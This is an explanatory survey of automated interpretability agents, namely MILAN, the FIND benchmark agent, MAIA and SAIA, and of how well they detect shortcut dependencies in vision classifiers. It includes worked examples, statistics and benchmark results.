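# Can automated interpretability agents find model failures that nobody anticipated?

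## What does it mean to find a failure that nobody anticipated?

An automated interpretability agent is a language model that runs experiments on another model, called the subject model, to explain that model's behavior. The agent chooses inputs, observes the responses, revises its ideas and writes a plain-language account of what the subject model relies on. The subject model may be an image classifier, an object detector or another language model. The language model that drives the agent is called its backbone. MAIA (2024) and SAIA (2025), both from a group at MIT and its partners, are two such agents for vision models.

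Agents are of interest because people who audit a model usually look for faults they already have in mind, such as a hiring model that treats women differently or a wildlife classifier that relies on the scenery. These tests are useful, but they don't show what else the model depends on. An agent that comes up with its own questions might find a fault that no auditor had thought to look for. Judging whether agents do this requires some agreement on what counts as finding a fault and what "new" means.

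### Shortcuts

Most of the faults at issue are shortcuts, also called spurious features, which predict the right answer in the training data but fail when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that recognises cows well only when they stand on grass, because it learned to use grass as a sign of "cow".

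In a hypothetical example, a team trains a classifier to tell corgis, labradors, dachshunds and bulldogs apart. In the team's photographs, 95% of each breed appear in one setting: corgis on beaches, labradors in snow, dachshunds in jungle and bulldogs in desert. The classifier names the right breed in 96% of the photographs held back for testing. When the team tests it on corgis in snow, labradors on beaches, dachshunds in desert and bulldogs in jungle, accuracy falls to 31%.

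A classifier that used only the scenery would score about 95% on the first test and zero on the second, because after the swap every background points to the wrong breed. One that used only the dog would score about the same on both. This classifier scored 96% and 31%, so it uses mostly the scenery and partly the dog. The pattern of errors also helps identify the cause. If the classifier labels most of the corgis in snow as labradors, the likely cause is the background, but if its errors are spread across all the breeds, the cause may be something else about the new photographs, such as bad light.

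*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset built on this plan, with four dog breeds, six backgrounds and about 152,000 computer-generated images. In one version, 97% of the bulldogs in the first training set and 87% in the second are in jungle, and the rest are on a beach, a background that all four breeds share. The test images show each breed against a background that was paired with a different breed in training. The two percentages differ so that a training method designed for robustness has a chance to detect that the link between breed and background is unstable.

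The team's first test could not have exposed the problem, because the held-back photographs had the same link between breed and place as the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues make this point with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three work on test images with the same layout, so those images can't show which rule the network uses. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had been using position.

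"Dependency" is a neutral word for a model's reliance on an attribute, which is any property of an input that one can name, such as a beach background, a red collar or a formal writing style. Whether a dependency is a failure is partly a human judgement. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) calls a visual feature "core" if it is always part of the object and "spurious" if it only tends to appear alongside it, as fingers do with sticking plasters. This distinction is fairly easy to make for objects but harder for decisions about people, where language ability may be irrelevant to one job and essential to another. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "bias" purely descriptively, for any systematic shift in a model's decisions that an attribute of the input causes, and leaves the question of whether the shift is wrong to a later audit.

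### What a fixed list can and cannot do

Before agents, the usual way to look for dependencies was to write down some candidate concepts and test each one. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a widely used test of this sort, called TCAV. The analyst picks a concept, such as stripes, and collects a set of images that show it and a set of random images. Both sets go through the network, and a simple linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by the network's internal activations at one layer. The direction at right angles to the dividing boundary, v, stands for "more striped". For each image x of a zebra, the analyst then computes

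S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the network's activations for the image at that layer and h turns activations into the score for "zebra". S(x) is positive if a small step towards "more striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. Since any set of images yields some direction, even a meaningless one, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from one half.

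Applied to the dog classifier, TCAV could score floppy ears, short legs and indoor lighting if the analyst had gathered images of each. All three might score as unimportant, which could reassure the analyst, but TCAV would give no score for beaches without a set of beach photographs. Analysts can add any concept they like, which is a strength of the method, but they have to think of it first. Singla and Feizi raised the same objection to earlier work on explaining failures in images, where people had to guess the possible failures in advance and could miss a model's use of other attributes.

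A fixed list of concepts can also distort the findings it does produce. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier with one method, changing only the labelled image collection that supplied the concepts. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and plaything and road with the other. A method that has to answer from a list will pick the nearest concept on it, and the reader may have no way to tell whether the match is good.

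An explanation of a model's behavior can help people confirm a problem they suspect without helping them notice one they don't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model that detects knee arthritis from X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. In the paper's user study, 200 people rated whether a dog breed classifier was fit for use. Some saw one of three kinds of explanation, and others saw only the model's predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. None of the explanations helped the unwarned group detect the problem. In the warned group, only the concept-based method helped, and only when the signal was visible. The study tested static explanations read by people, so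 it is not evidence about agents.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this distinction in general terms. In some tasks the concept is an input that someone names and the method detects or acts on, while in others it is an output that the method has to come up with. They note that having a language model write the list of concepts does not by itself move a method from the first group to the second. For instance, some image classifiers decide using a set of named concepts. A language model can now propose those concepts in place of an expert, but the set is still complete before training starts.

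An agent might get further because it can add to its list as it works. It can look at how the subject model responds, form an idea it did not start with, test it, and use the result to come up with another. It can also create inputs. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) observed in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that interpretability tools had found comparatively few previously unknown bugs, partly because the tools depend on a dataset, which limits the search to features already in it. If the dog team's photographs contain no corgi in snow, an agent with an image generator can make one. However, the agent still has to think of snow, and its backbone can propose only what it can put into words.

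### From a hypothesis to a finding

A hypothesis here is a statement that the subject model's output depends on a given attribute, such as "the classifier relies on beaches to recognise corgis". Hypotheses are easy to propose. A common starting point is a set of exemplars, the inputs from a dataset that make the subject model, or a single unit inside it, respond most strongly. If the fifteen photographs with the highest corgi scores all show sand, beaches are an obvious guess.

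Labels based on exemplars are only guesses, because exemplars tend to share more than one feature. Singla and Feizi show a unit for which the most strongly activating images contain both a cougar and wires. A heatmap of the important pixels covered both. The researchers had to alter an image to increase the unit's response before it became clear that the unit responded to the wires. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MAIA, describes earlier automatic labelling methods as useful almost exclusively for generating hypotheses.

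To test a hypothesis, researchers change one attribute of an input and check whether the output changes. The original and changed inputs form a counterfactual pair, meant to differ only in that attribute. Arcuschin and colleagues, who study language models that make yes-or-no decisions, show two loan applications with identical finances that differ only in a sentence about religious affiliation. For the dog classifier, the team could take 200 corgis and paste each one first onto a beach and then onto snow. Suppose the classifier is right only on the beach in 134 pairs, right only in the snow in 4, and right on both or wrong on both in the other 62. If the background made no difference, the 138 pairs with only one right answer should split about evenly between beach and snow, but they split 134 to 4. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, gives the probability of a split at least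 this uneven arising by chance. Accuracy is (134 − 4) / 200, or 65 percentage points, higher on the beach than in the snow.

The definition says "meant" because an edit can change more than intended. Snow also changes the light, and pasting leaves an edge around the dog. A careful team would also paste some corgis from one beach onto another. If accuracy fell there too, the team would suspect the editing.

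A positive test is not enough to establish a finding. An agent that tries forty false hypotheses, each at the usual 5% threshold, will on average "confirm" two of them. An agent that tests an idea on the same photographs that suggested it partly repeats the original observation. Arcuschin and colleagues guard against both problems. They divide the 5% by the number of concepts that enter testing, and they separate proposing concepts from testing them. A language model proposes concepts after reading only 30 inputs per task, without seeing the subject model's answers, and the statistical tests then run on between 766 and 2,500 inputs. Here, a finding is a hypothesis that has passed a test it could have failed, on inputs other than the ones that suggested it, with an effect of known size and some allowance for the number of ideas tried. Readers can't tell from the wording alone whether an agent's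 closing statement that a classifier "relies on beaches" reports a finding or only restates a hypothesis.

Researchers can check an explanation against a known answer in one situation, which is when they have planted the dependency themselves. They build a reliance or behaviour into a subject model and then see whether a method recovers it. Casper and colleagues planted twelve, one of which led an image classifier to label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. They add that success at this should not count as a sufficient measure of a tool's value. One possible reason is that a single strong, odd association, like the one with the fork, may be easier or harder to find than the faint and tangled ones that ordinary training produces.

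### Three senses of "new"

Works in this field claim novelty in several ways. Arcuschin and colleagues use "previously unknown biases" to mean biases that earlier manual analysis had not covered. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind SAIA, claims to find "previously unreported" dependencies in widely used vision models. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have specified it as the answer beforehand, even if the concept itself is familiar. A result can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. The three senses that follow are meant for comparing such results and are not an established classification.

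In the weakest sense, a result is new if the agent's instructions did not name it. Suppose someone asks an agent what the dog classifier relies on, without mentioning scenery, and the agent reports that it relies on beaches in the background. This counts as new even if the team that assembled the photographs already knew about the beaches. TCAV could not have produced this result without a person supplying the concept.

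A result is a new instance if nobody had documented the dependency in this model, but other models are known to have similar ones. Suppose a company releases a breed classifier and an agent finds that it recognises Afghan hounds by the show leads they wear. No one had reported this about that classifier, and its users would want to know. But other models are known to rely on accompanying objects, so an experienced auditor could have had leads, collars and bowls on a checklist from the start.

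A new kind of failure is a dependency on a type of attribute that no earlier list or study had named. This sense comes closest to a failure nobody anticipated. Suppose the score for "corgi" depended on whether the dog's shadow falls to its left or right, because one photographer took most of the corgi pictures on the same stretch of coast in the mornings. If no earlier work had mentioned the direction of shadows or anything close to it, a checklist compiled from everything published so far would miss the problem.

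The first sense concerns what the agent was told, and one can check it by reading the instructions. The other two concern what people had already written down, and checking them requires a search of earlier work. A failure can be new in one sense but not in another. For example, an agent explicitly told to test backgrounds on a model that nobody has examined may find a new instance that is not new in the first sense.

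Whether a failure counts as a new kind also depends on how broadly one defines a "kind". If "context" is a single kind, hardly anything in a photograph outside the object itself could be new, but if "beaches" and "lakeshores" are separate kinds, every result is new. A workable choice is to define kinds about as broadly as published lists already do. Li and colleagues, summarising earlier research on vision models, mention pose, colour, background scenery, co-occurring objects and the demographic traits of people in the picture. A dependency that falls into one of those categories is at most a new instance of a known kind, however surprising the particular case.

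All three senses are independent of whether a result is true. The shadow hypothesis would be just as novel if it were false, and the beach dependency is real although it would surprise no one. Planted dependencies offer the firmest check on truth, but they can be new only in the first sense, because the researchers who planted them had already thought of them.

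## How does an agent investigate a vision model?

Agents that investigate vision models grew out of the narrower task of describing what a single unit inside an image network responds to. Between 2022 and 2025, overlapping groups of researchers at MIT and partner institutions built four systems that progressed from this task to finding faults in models. MILAN wrote descriptions without running experiments. The Automated Interpretability Agent ran experiments, but only in text. MAIA could work with images, and SAIA also tested its own conclusions.

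### MILAN: labels in one pass

MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, starts from a unit's exemplars. It uses the top 15 images, each with a mask that marks the regions responsible. Earlier labelling methods matched such images against a fixed list of concepts. MILAN writes a free phrase instead, and chooses the phrase d with the highest value of

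log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where E is the set of exemplars, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe those exemplars as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all. The second term penalises phrases that fit almost anything. The weight λ, which the researchers set to 0.2, controls the size of the penalty.

Suppose the exemplars for a unit in the dog classifier all show corgis on beaches. A person would describe them as "animals" with probability 0.10 and as "dogs on sand" with probability 0.06, so "animals" would score higher on the first term alone. But people use "animals" for 5% of all units and "dogs on sand" for only 0.05%. With the penalty, "animals" scores −1.70 and "dogs on sand" scores −1.29, so MILAN picks the more specific phrase.

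Both probabilities come from models that Hernandez and colleagues trained on human descriptions. They took about 20,000 units from seven vision models, showed each unit's exemplars to three online workers, and collected 60,000 descriptions. MILAN can combine words in ways that no worker did, but it does badly on content that its training data didn't cover. It labelled one unit "noodle dishes" where a person had written "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", and it labelled a unit that responded to sea life "similar color patterns". Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) write in *CoSy* that this dependence on a labelled dataset limits MILAN's use for other tasks.

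Even so, MILAN helped its makers find something that was not obvious. They used it to label units in 12 classifiers that other researchers had trained on a version of ImageNet, a large standard image collection, with every face blurred. Then they searched the labels for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth". They found 142 units that responded to human faces, compared with 213 in the same kinds of model trained on ordinary ImageNet. Several of the 142 seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. The researchers already suspected that models trained on blurred faces might still have face units, and they chose the search words to check. They noticed the stronger responses to particular groups only when they looked at the units that the search returned.

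MILAN can't check its labels. It labels a unit from exemplar images in one pass and never shows the unit a new image, so when all the exemplars share several features, it can't tell which of those features the unit responds to.

### The Automated Interpretability Agent: experiments in text

The next system, the Automated Interpretability Agent (AIA), let a language model choose the inputs. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) gave the agent a function that it could run but not look inside, along with a short instruction to work out what the function did. The agent ran the function on some inputs, read the outputs, picked more inputs and then wrote a description of the function. It handled only text and numbers, so it could not examine a vision model.

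The researchers built FIND, a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions whose behavior was already known, to check whether the descriptions were right. About half of the functions operate on numbers, and most of the rest operate on strings of letters. A smaller group imitates components of a language model. Some of these take a word and return a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the word relates to a hidden concept.

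In one published run, an agent with GPT-4 as its backbone had to identify a hidden concept, which was road transport. It began by testing "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". "Car" scored 0.98 and the others scored close to zero. The second batch was mostly emotions but included "bicycle", which scored 0.41, and "airplane", which scored 0.001. The agent's next hypothesis was transport, so it tested more vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost zero. In the last batch, "motorcycle" scored 0.95 and "scooter" 0.54, while "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship" scored near zero. The agent concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles.

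That is nearly right, but trains also travel on the ground, and the low score for "train" was evidence that the concept was narrower. The agent had this result two steps before the end and did not follow it up.

Schwettmann and colleagues scored descriptions with a test in which another language model reads the description and picks which of three inputs it fits. Guessing gives a score of about 0.33. On the hidden-concept functions, the GPT-4 agent scored 0.56 by experimenting. It scored 0.89 when the researchers didn't let it experiment and instead gave it ten ready-made inputs with their outputs, two of which were related to the concept. It scored 0.89 again with both, so experiments added nothing on these functions once the agent had the ready-made inputs. Experiments did help on functions that encode facts, such as one that turns a country into its capital. On those, GPT-4 scored 0.78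 with experiments alone, 0.74 with the ready-made inputs alone and 0.92 with both.

The agent seems to have scored only 0.56 because of the words it tried first. Language models tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". If the hidden concept is arachnids or *The New York Times*, none of those words gets a response, so the agent has no lead to follow. Its experiments were poor at supplying an idea, though they helped refine one it already had. This is a problem for finding unanticipated failures, because the remedy was a list that people had written with the answer in mind. With a real model, exemplars from a dataset can serve the same purpose, but only for things that the dataset contains.

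FIND also includes functions with exceptions, such as one that returns the capital of every country except those in South America, where it returns "undefined". These resemble hidden faults because the function works for almost every input but fails for one group. Schwettmann and colleagues found that agents could miss such exceptions when they covered a small part of the possible inputs. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Agents built on weaker language models did far worse. Those using Llama 2, an open model from Meta, often made up a function's outputs without running it.

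### MAIA: programs that test images

MAIA (2024) applied the same loop to vision models. Its backbone was GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. At the start of a run, the backbone receives a description of the Python functions it may use, followed by the user's query. Rott Shaham and colleagues give example queries, such as describing the behaviour of one numbered unit or finding the contexts in which a model fails to classify labradors.

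The agent writes a short Python program, which a standard interpreter runs. The program sends images to the subject model and returns the results to the agent as numbers and pictures. The agent reads them, revises its hypotheses and writes another program. When it considers the question settled, it stops writing code and gives a description and a short label.

In these programs, the subject model is a function that takes images. For each image it returns a number, which can be the activation of a single unit, as in the labelling task, or the score of a class such as "corgi". When the subject is a single unit, the function also returns a copy of the image that highlights the regions with the strongest response. With class scores, MAIA can use the same tools to audit the model by searching for settings in which the corgi score drops.

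MAIA often begins by retrieving the top 15 exemplars from ImageNet's validation set. That makes sense given the results on FIND, because exemplars give the agent a starting point it might not reach by guessing.

The agent can also generate images by writing prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.5, a text-to-image model. This lets it change a scene one element at a time. The instructions give the example of a fox and a rabbit watching a film under a starry sky, then a fox and a bear under the same sky, then the fox and rabbit at sunrise.

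The agent uses the editing tool to alter an existing image. It writes an instruction, such as to add antelope horns to a horse, and a model called InstructPix2Pix carries it out. The original and edited images form a counterfactual pair. MAIA is instructed to request replacements ("replace the bow tie with a plain shirt") rather than removals, because the editor handles removals badly. Both image models sometimes don't return what the agent requested.

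An agent whose hypothesis involves beaches may mistake an ambiguous picture for a beach. To limit this, MAIA can send images to a fresh instance of GPT-4V without giving it the hypotheses or the earlier experiments. The fresh instance describes each image separately or summarises what a group of images has in common. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that MAIA used this tool when its earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images were complicated. Because the fresh instance is still the same model, it can correct for biases that built up during the run but not for those that every copy of GPT-4V shares.

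Finally, the agent keeps a log of images, scores and notes, and later experiments can use only what it has recorded. The researchers prompt MAIA to log its results after each experiment but let it choose which ones, so it has some control over the evidence it can use later.

A hypothetical run on the dog classifier shows how these tools combine. The query is what the corgi score depends on apart from the corgi. MAIA's first program fetches the exemplars and asks the fresh instance what they share, and the answer is "short-legged dogs on sand beside water". MAIA lists sand, water and bright light as hypotheses. Its second program generates images of a corgi on a beach (which scores 0.94), in a sandpit (0.52), beside a lake (0.61) and in a sunny car park (0.33). Bright light alone seems to have little effect. The third program makes two edited copies of the beach image, one with snow instead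 of sand and one with a brick wall instead of the sea, and both score lower than the original. MAIA reports that the classifier relies on sand and water together.

The design of this run is sensible, but the conclusion rests on six generated images and one editing model. A careful person would repeat each condition many times before believing it. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA needs human supervision because it draws conclusions from small samples. The run otherwise resembles what they saw when they asked MAIA to examine units in a classifier trained on the Spawrious dog images. MAIA often tried all four breeds in different environments, and if a unit's exemplars all had the same background, it tested whether the background mattered.

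Because the tools are ordinary functions, researchers can replace them or add others without changing the agent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes agents with the same structure whose tools read or alter a model's internal activations. According to the survey, researchers have yet to solve the problem of making such tools give agents a large advantage over agents that only observe behaviour.

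### How good were MAIA's labels?

MAIA's main tests were about labeling units, not finding failures of whole models. They date from 2024 and reflect what GPT-4V could do, so they are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

Rott Shaham and colleagues sampled 100 units from each of three networks: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, which learned from unlabelled images; and the image half of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with text. Eight interpretability researchers also labelled a quarter of these units using MAIA's tools. They took a median of 7 interactions per unit and up to 39 on hard ones.

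Nobody knows the true function of a unit in a trained network, so the team tested whether each label predicted the unit's behaviour. GPT-4 read the labels from MAIA, MILAN and the human experts, and wrote prompts for images that should and should not activate the unit. Another instance of GPT-4 matched each label to the prompts that fitted it best and worst. An image generator made images from the prompts, and the team measured how strongly the unit responded to them.

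MAIA did better than MILAN mainly in the later layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, images that matched MAIA's labels produced an average activation of 7.10, compared with 5.41 for MILAN and 7.89 for the experts. One block earlier, MAIA and MILAN tied at 1.28, while the experts reached 2.59. The experts' labels did better than MAIA's in the later layers of all three networks, though only slightly in the last block of CLIP. MAIA's did better in most of the early layers.

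To test MAIA against known answers, the researchers built 85 synthetic neurons from an object detector and a segmentation model. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes or pizza, some to either of two, such as trucks or trains, and others to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw a neuron's true label next to two candidate descriptions and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to the human experts' in 53%. They preferred the experts' description to MILAN's in 83%.

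The experts beat MILAN by a wider margin than MAIA did, yet lost narrowly to MAIA. One likely reason for this inconsistency is that the experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons, so the comparisons cover different sets. The concepts came from the descriptions used to train MILAN, so the vocabulary should not have put MILAN at a disadvantage.

The 53% result shows that MAIA was about as good as experts, but only at identifying everyday concepts that have a name. A synthetic neuron can respond only to something the detector can find from a text prompt. Rott Shaham and colleagues point out that this excludes edge detection and patterns like the spokes shared by flowers and bicycle wheels. The test also contains no case in which the right answer would have surprised anyone.

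The team also ran an ablation study on the quarter of the units that the experts had labelled, testing MAIA without generated images, without exemplars, and with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in place of Stable Diffusion. Both reduced versions still worked, but neither matched the full system's average accuracy. The table gives the average activation on images that should excite the unit. The scales differ between networks, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

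| Source of images | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet exemplars only | 3.53 | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 3.56 | 1.98 | 3.62 |
| DALL-E 3 | 4.64 | 1.88 | 4.34 |

For ResNet-152, adding image generation made almost no difference with the weaker generator but a large one with DALL-E 3. For CLIP, adding image generation helped, and switching to DALL-E 3 helped further. DINO gained from image generation but not from the switch to DALL-E 3. Rott Shaham and colleagues infer that the quality of the tools may have limited MAIA more than its skill in using them. If so, the experts' lead in the later layers would need another explanation, because they used the same tools.

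Other groups have since run MAIA with different backbones. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a comparison of labelling methods, used GPT-4o because it was cheaper and better than GPT-4V. The first run produced no description for about 10 units in one network and about 20 in another, so these needed a second run. The researchers had first tried three open models, but these wrote code that would not run, lost track of the images in long prompts and accepted only one image at a time. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* (2026) had adapted MAIA for open models that run locally. Its shortened instructions call for small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits per program, and the agent has to conclude after 25 rounds.

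### SAIA: testing the conclusion

MAIA decides when to stop experimenting, and it sometimes stops too early. In one case, it generated an underwater scene that activated a unit more strongly than any exemplar had. It then stopped testing and reported an overly specific label based on that one image.

SAIA (2025) adds a check at this point. Its first stage is close to MAIA's loop, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the backbone. Li and colleagues made the programs more flexible, so SAIA can write several blocks of code in one experiment, reuse variables from earlier ones and display results in any format. It always studies the score for a whole concept, such as "vase", and looks for attributes that raise or lower that score while a vase is still in the picture.

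The second stage begins when SAIA states a conclusion. A language model that took no part in the experiments reads the conclusion and writes 20 image prompts, ten describing the target object with the attribute SAIA named and ten describing it without. (The paper's main text gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the prompt writer, but its appendix gives GPT-4o.) A text-to-image model then generates the images, and the subject model scores them. If the conclusion is right, the images with the attribute should score high and those without it should score low.

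If the average scores of the two groups differ by more than a threshold that the researchers set empirically, SAIA reports its conclusion and stops. If not, it gets back the 20 images with their prompts and scores, and a set of real exemplars. It looks for what the high-scoring images share, whichever group they came from, then forms new hypotheses and returns to the first stage. Li and colleagues allow up to ten rounds, but most runs end after two to four. If no conclusion has passed by the tenth round, SAIA returns the one whose predictions came closest, which is usually the latest.

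Li and colleagues illustrate this with teddy bears. After its first experiments, SAIA concluded that the subject model recognised teddy bears more readily in educational settings. It checked this with pictures of teddy bears in such settings, which should have scored high, and elsewhere, which should have scored low. The scores did not split this way. The highest came from pictures of a child interacting directly with the bear, and a generic educational setting was not enough. SAIA's hypotheses in the next round were therefore about contact with a child.

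The first conclusion was a natural mistake. Pictures of classrooms and nurseries tend to include children, so they would score well even if the room had no effect on the score. Pictures of a bear alone on a classroom shelf and of a child hugging a bear at home can separate the two explanations. The prompt writer did not need to be told this. Its prompts keep the named attribute constant within each group and let everything else vary, so the pictures may include children outside the classroom and classrooms without children.

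This also means that the check can miss the same mistake. If every generated classroom had happened to include a child playing with the bear, and no other picture had, "educational settings" would have passed. The check tests whether a description predicts the scores of 20 new images, not whether the attribute it describes causes those scores. The edited pairs in the first stage are better suited to testing causes.

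SAIA still improves on MAIA by the standard that a finding should pass a test on fresh inputs. It tests each conclusion on images that did not suggest it, and if the conclusion fails, it uses those images only as hints for the next one. Its weakness is that it can try up to ten conclusions with only 20 images for each, so one might pass by luck, and the threshold stays the same no matter how many have already failed.

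In the second stage, too, the agent chooses the topic. It can reject "educational settings" or narrow it to "a child holding the bear" because the evidence for the better description is visible in the pictures. If the model also relied on the direction of the light, and neither the agent nor the prompt writer thought to vary the light, the pattern would show up in the scores only by chance.

The method is cheap. Li and colleagues put the cost of a ten-round run at about $3, with each round taking 10 to 20 minutes on a single graphics card. A typical run of two to four rounds would therefore take 20 to 80 minutes, and a ten-round run 100 to 200 minutes. Each run covers one concept in one model, so a classifier with 1,000 classes would need 1,000 runs. At three rounds of 15 minutes per run, these would take one graphics card 750 hours, or about a month, and cost less than $3,000.

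## How well do vision agents detect known or planted shortcuts?

Two experiments tested vision agents on shortcuts the researchers already knew about. In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA, built on GPT-4V, examine a classifier they had trained on the Spawrious dog images. In 2025, Li and colleagues ran SAIA, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 130 models with planted dependencies. Newer language models have since replaced both GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

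The dog classifier learned its shortcut from lopsided training data, as ordinary models do, so nobody knows exactly how much each of its units relies on the background. Li and colleagues instead wrote their dependencies as explicit rules, which gives every model an exact right answer, but none of these models learned its dependency.

### MAIA and the dog classifier

Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on 22,810 Spawrious images and held back another 2,534. It was 73.1% accurate on the test images, which pair dog breeds with different backgrounds than the training images do. The classifier relied partly on the background, but much less than the hypothetical classifier whose accuracy fell to 31%.

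The researchers wanted to make the classifier more robust without collecting new data. Its last layer has 512 units, and a final step predicts the breed from their activations. Some units may respond to a breed against any background, while others respond partly or wholly to the background. A new final step that left out the units tied to a background should do better when the backgrounds change.

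To get a manageable number of units, the researchers used L1 regularisation. They fitted a logistic regression, which scores each breed by a weighted sum of the activations, and chose the weights w₁, w₂, … that minimise

prediction error + c · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The term multiplied by c penalizes the use of a unit. As c grows, more weights drop to exactly zero, and the units that keep nonzero weights are those most useful for reducing the error. The researchers adjusted c until 50 units were left.

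MAIA then investigated each of the 50 units in a separate run and labelled it either "selective", meaning that it responds to a single breed in any setting, or "spurious". It labelled 22 units selective. The researchers fitted a new logistic regression to those 22, without the penalty, using the held-back images, in which breed and background were still linked. Accuracy on the test images rose to 0.837.

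| How the units were chosen | Units | Balanced images used? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 512 | No | 0.731 |
| L1 regularisation | 50 | No | 0.779 |
| At random from the 50 | 22 | No | 0.705 |
| L1 regularisation | 22 | No | 0.757 |
| MILAN's labels | 23 | No | 0.786 |
| GPT-4V's labels, no experiments | 23 | No | 0.690 |
| MAIA | 22 | No | 0.837 |
| L1 regularisation, tuned for accuracy | 147 | Yes | 0.830 |
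| L1 regularisation | 22 | Yes | 0.865 |

Using fewer units does not explain the gain. When L1 regularisation cut the set from 50 units to 22 on the unbalanced images, accuracy fell from 0.779 to 0.757. L1 regularisation keeps units that predict the breed in the images it receives, and in those images the background predicts the breed well. On sets of 320 balanced images, which remove the link between breed and background, it picked 22 units that reached 0.865. MAIA closed about three quarters of the gap between 0.757 and 0.865 without any balanced images.

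Some of that difference may come from the refitting, because the researchers tested the L1 models with the L1 penalty still on their weights but put MAIA's 22 units into a regression without it. MAIA's figure also comes from a single selection of units. Accuracy varied by about 0.05 across 100 random selections of 22 units, so a second run of MAIA might have given a noticeably different result.

The GPT-4V row is the best evidence here that experiments help. When GPT-4V, MAIA's own backbone, only described each unit's exemplars, the selected units did slightly worse than random selections. This makes sense, because exemplars alone can't show whether a unit needs the background they share. But the two procedures also selected units differently. For MILAN and GPT-4V, the researchers kept every unit whose label mentioned dogs but not their surroundings. A unit that responds to all four breeds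 would pass that test, but MAIA was told to reject such units.

### What the prompt told MAIA

Rott Shaham and colleagues state that they never specified the spurious correlations to MAIA. Their prompt, which they publish in full, doesn't match breeds to backgrounds, but it names the four breeds and lists the environments in the training images (beach, desert, muddy park, jungle and snow). It defines a unit as spurious if the unit responds to a breed only in specific contexts, and includes an instruction to test "concepts like different dog breeds or background features".

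The researchers did this so that MAIA would avoid images unlike anything the classifier had seen, such as close-ups or other breeds, because a unit's response to those would provide little evidence about how robust it is. But with this prompt, MAIA didn't need to work out that the background might be the problem. It could try all 20 combinations of the four breeds and five environments. The instructions named the dependence on background, so it is not a new finding here even in the weakest sense.

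MAIA also didn't have to identify what a unit responded to. Its prompt instructs it to label a unit spurious if the unit responds to more than one breed, even if MAIA is not sure why, and to lean towards "spurious" when in doubt. A unit that responded to the short legs of both corgis and dachshunds would count as spurious, although short legs are part of the dogs. An agent could therefore score well on this task without reporting that the classifier uses backgrounds.

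The experiment shows that MAIA could sort units by robustness and that the sorting improved the classifier. It did not test whether MAIA would have discovered the shortcut. To test that, the researchers would have had to omit the list of environments and the word "background", then check whether MAIA's explanations mentioned scenery. The 0.865 result also depends on prior knowledge, because a team can balance its images by background only if it already suspects the background.

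MAIA probably also had the advantage of test images that looked much like the classifier's training images. Lynch and colleagues made the Spawrious images with Stable Diffusion v1.4, and MAIA made its test images with v1.5. Rott Shaham and colleagues point out that these are different models, but they are closely related. An agent that uses generated images to investigate a classifier trained on photographs would not have this advantage.

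### SAIA's 130 models

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of models that each detect one type of object and respond more strongly when a particular attribute is present. The table groups the models by attribute, using the lists in the paper's appendix.

| Attribute | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of a person in the picture | 40 | Tie worn by a man; tie worn by a woman |
| Setting | 33 | Bird on a beach; vase in a kitchen |
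| Colour | 25 | Red bus; blue umbrella |
| Age of a person in the picture | 20 | Glasses worn by an older person |
| State of the object | 7 | Kite in flight; vase with flowers |
| Material | 6 | Wooden chair; ceramic bowl |

(The lists add up to 131 models, one more than the total that the paper states.)

Li and colleagues count 18 kinds of dependency, but they count each colour and each setting separately. Red, green, blue, black and white make up five of the 18. There are six kinds if they are defined about as broadly as in published lists. Apart from some deliberately reversed stereotypes, all of them come from weaknesses that earlier research had found in vision models. The benchmark can therefore show whether an agent finds familiar kinds of dependency, but not whether it can find new ones.

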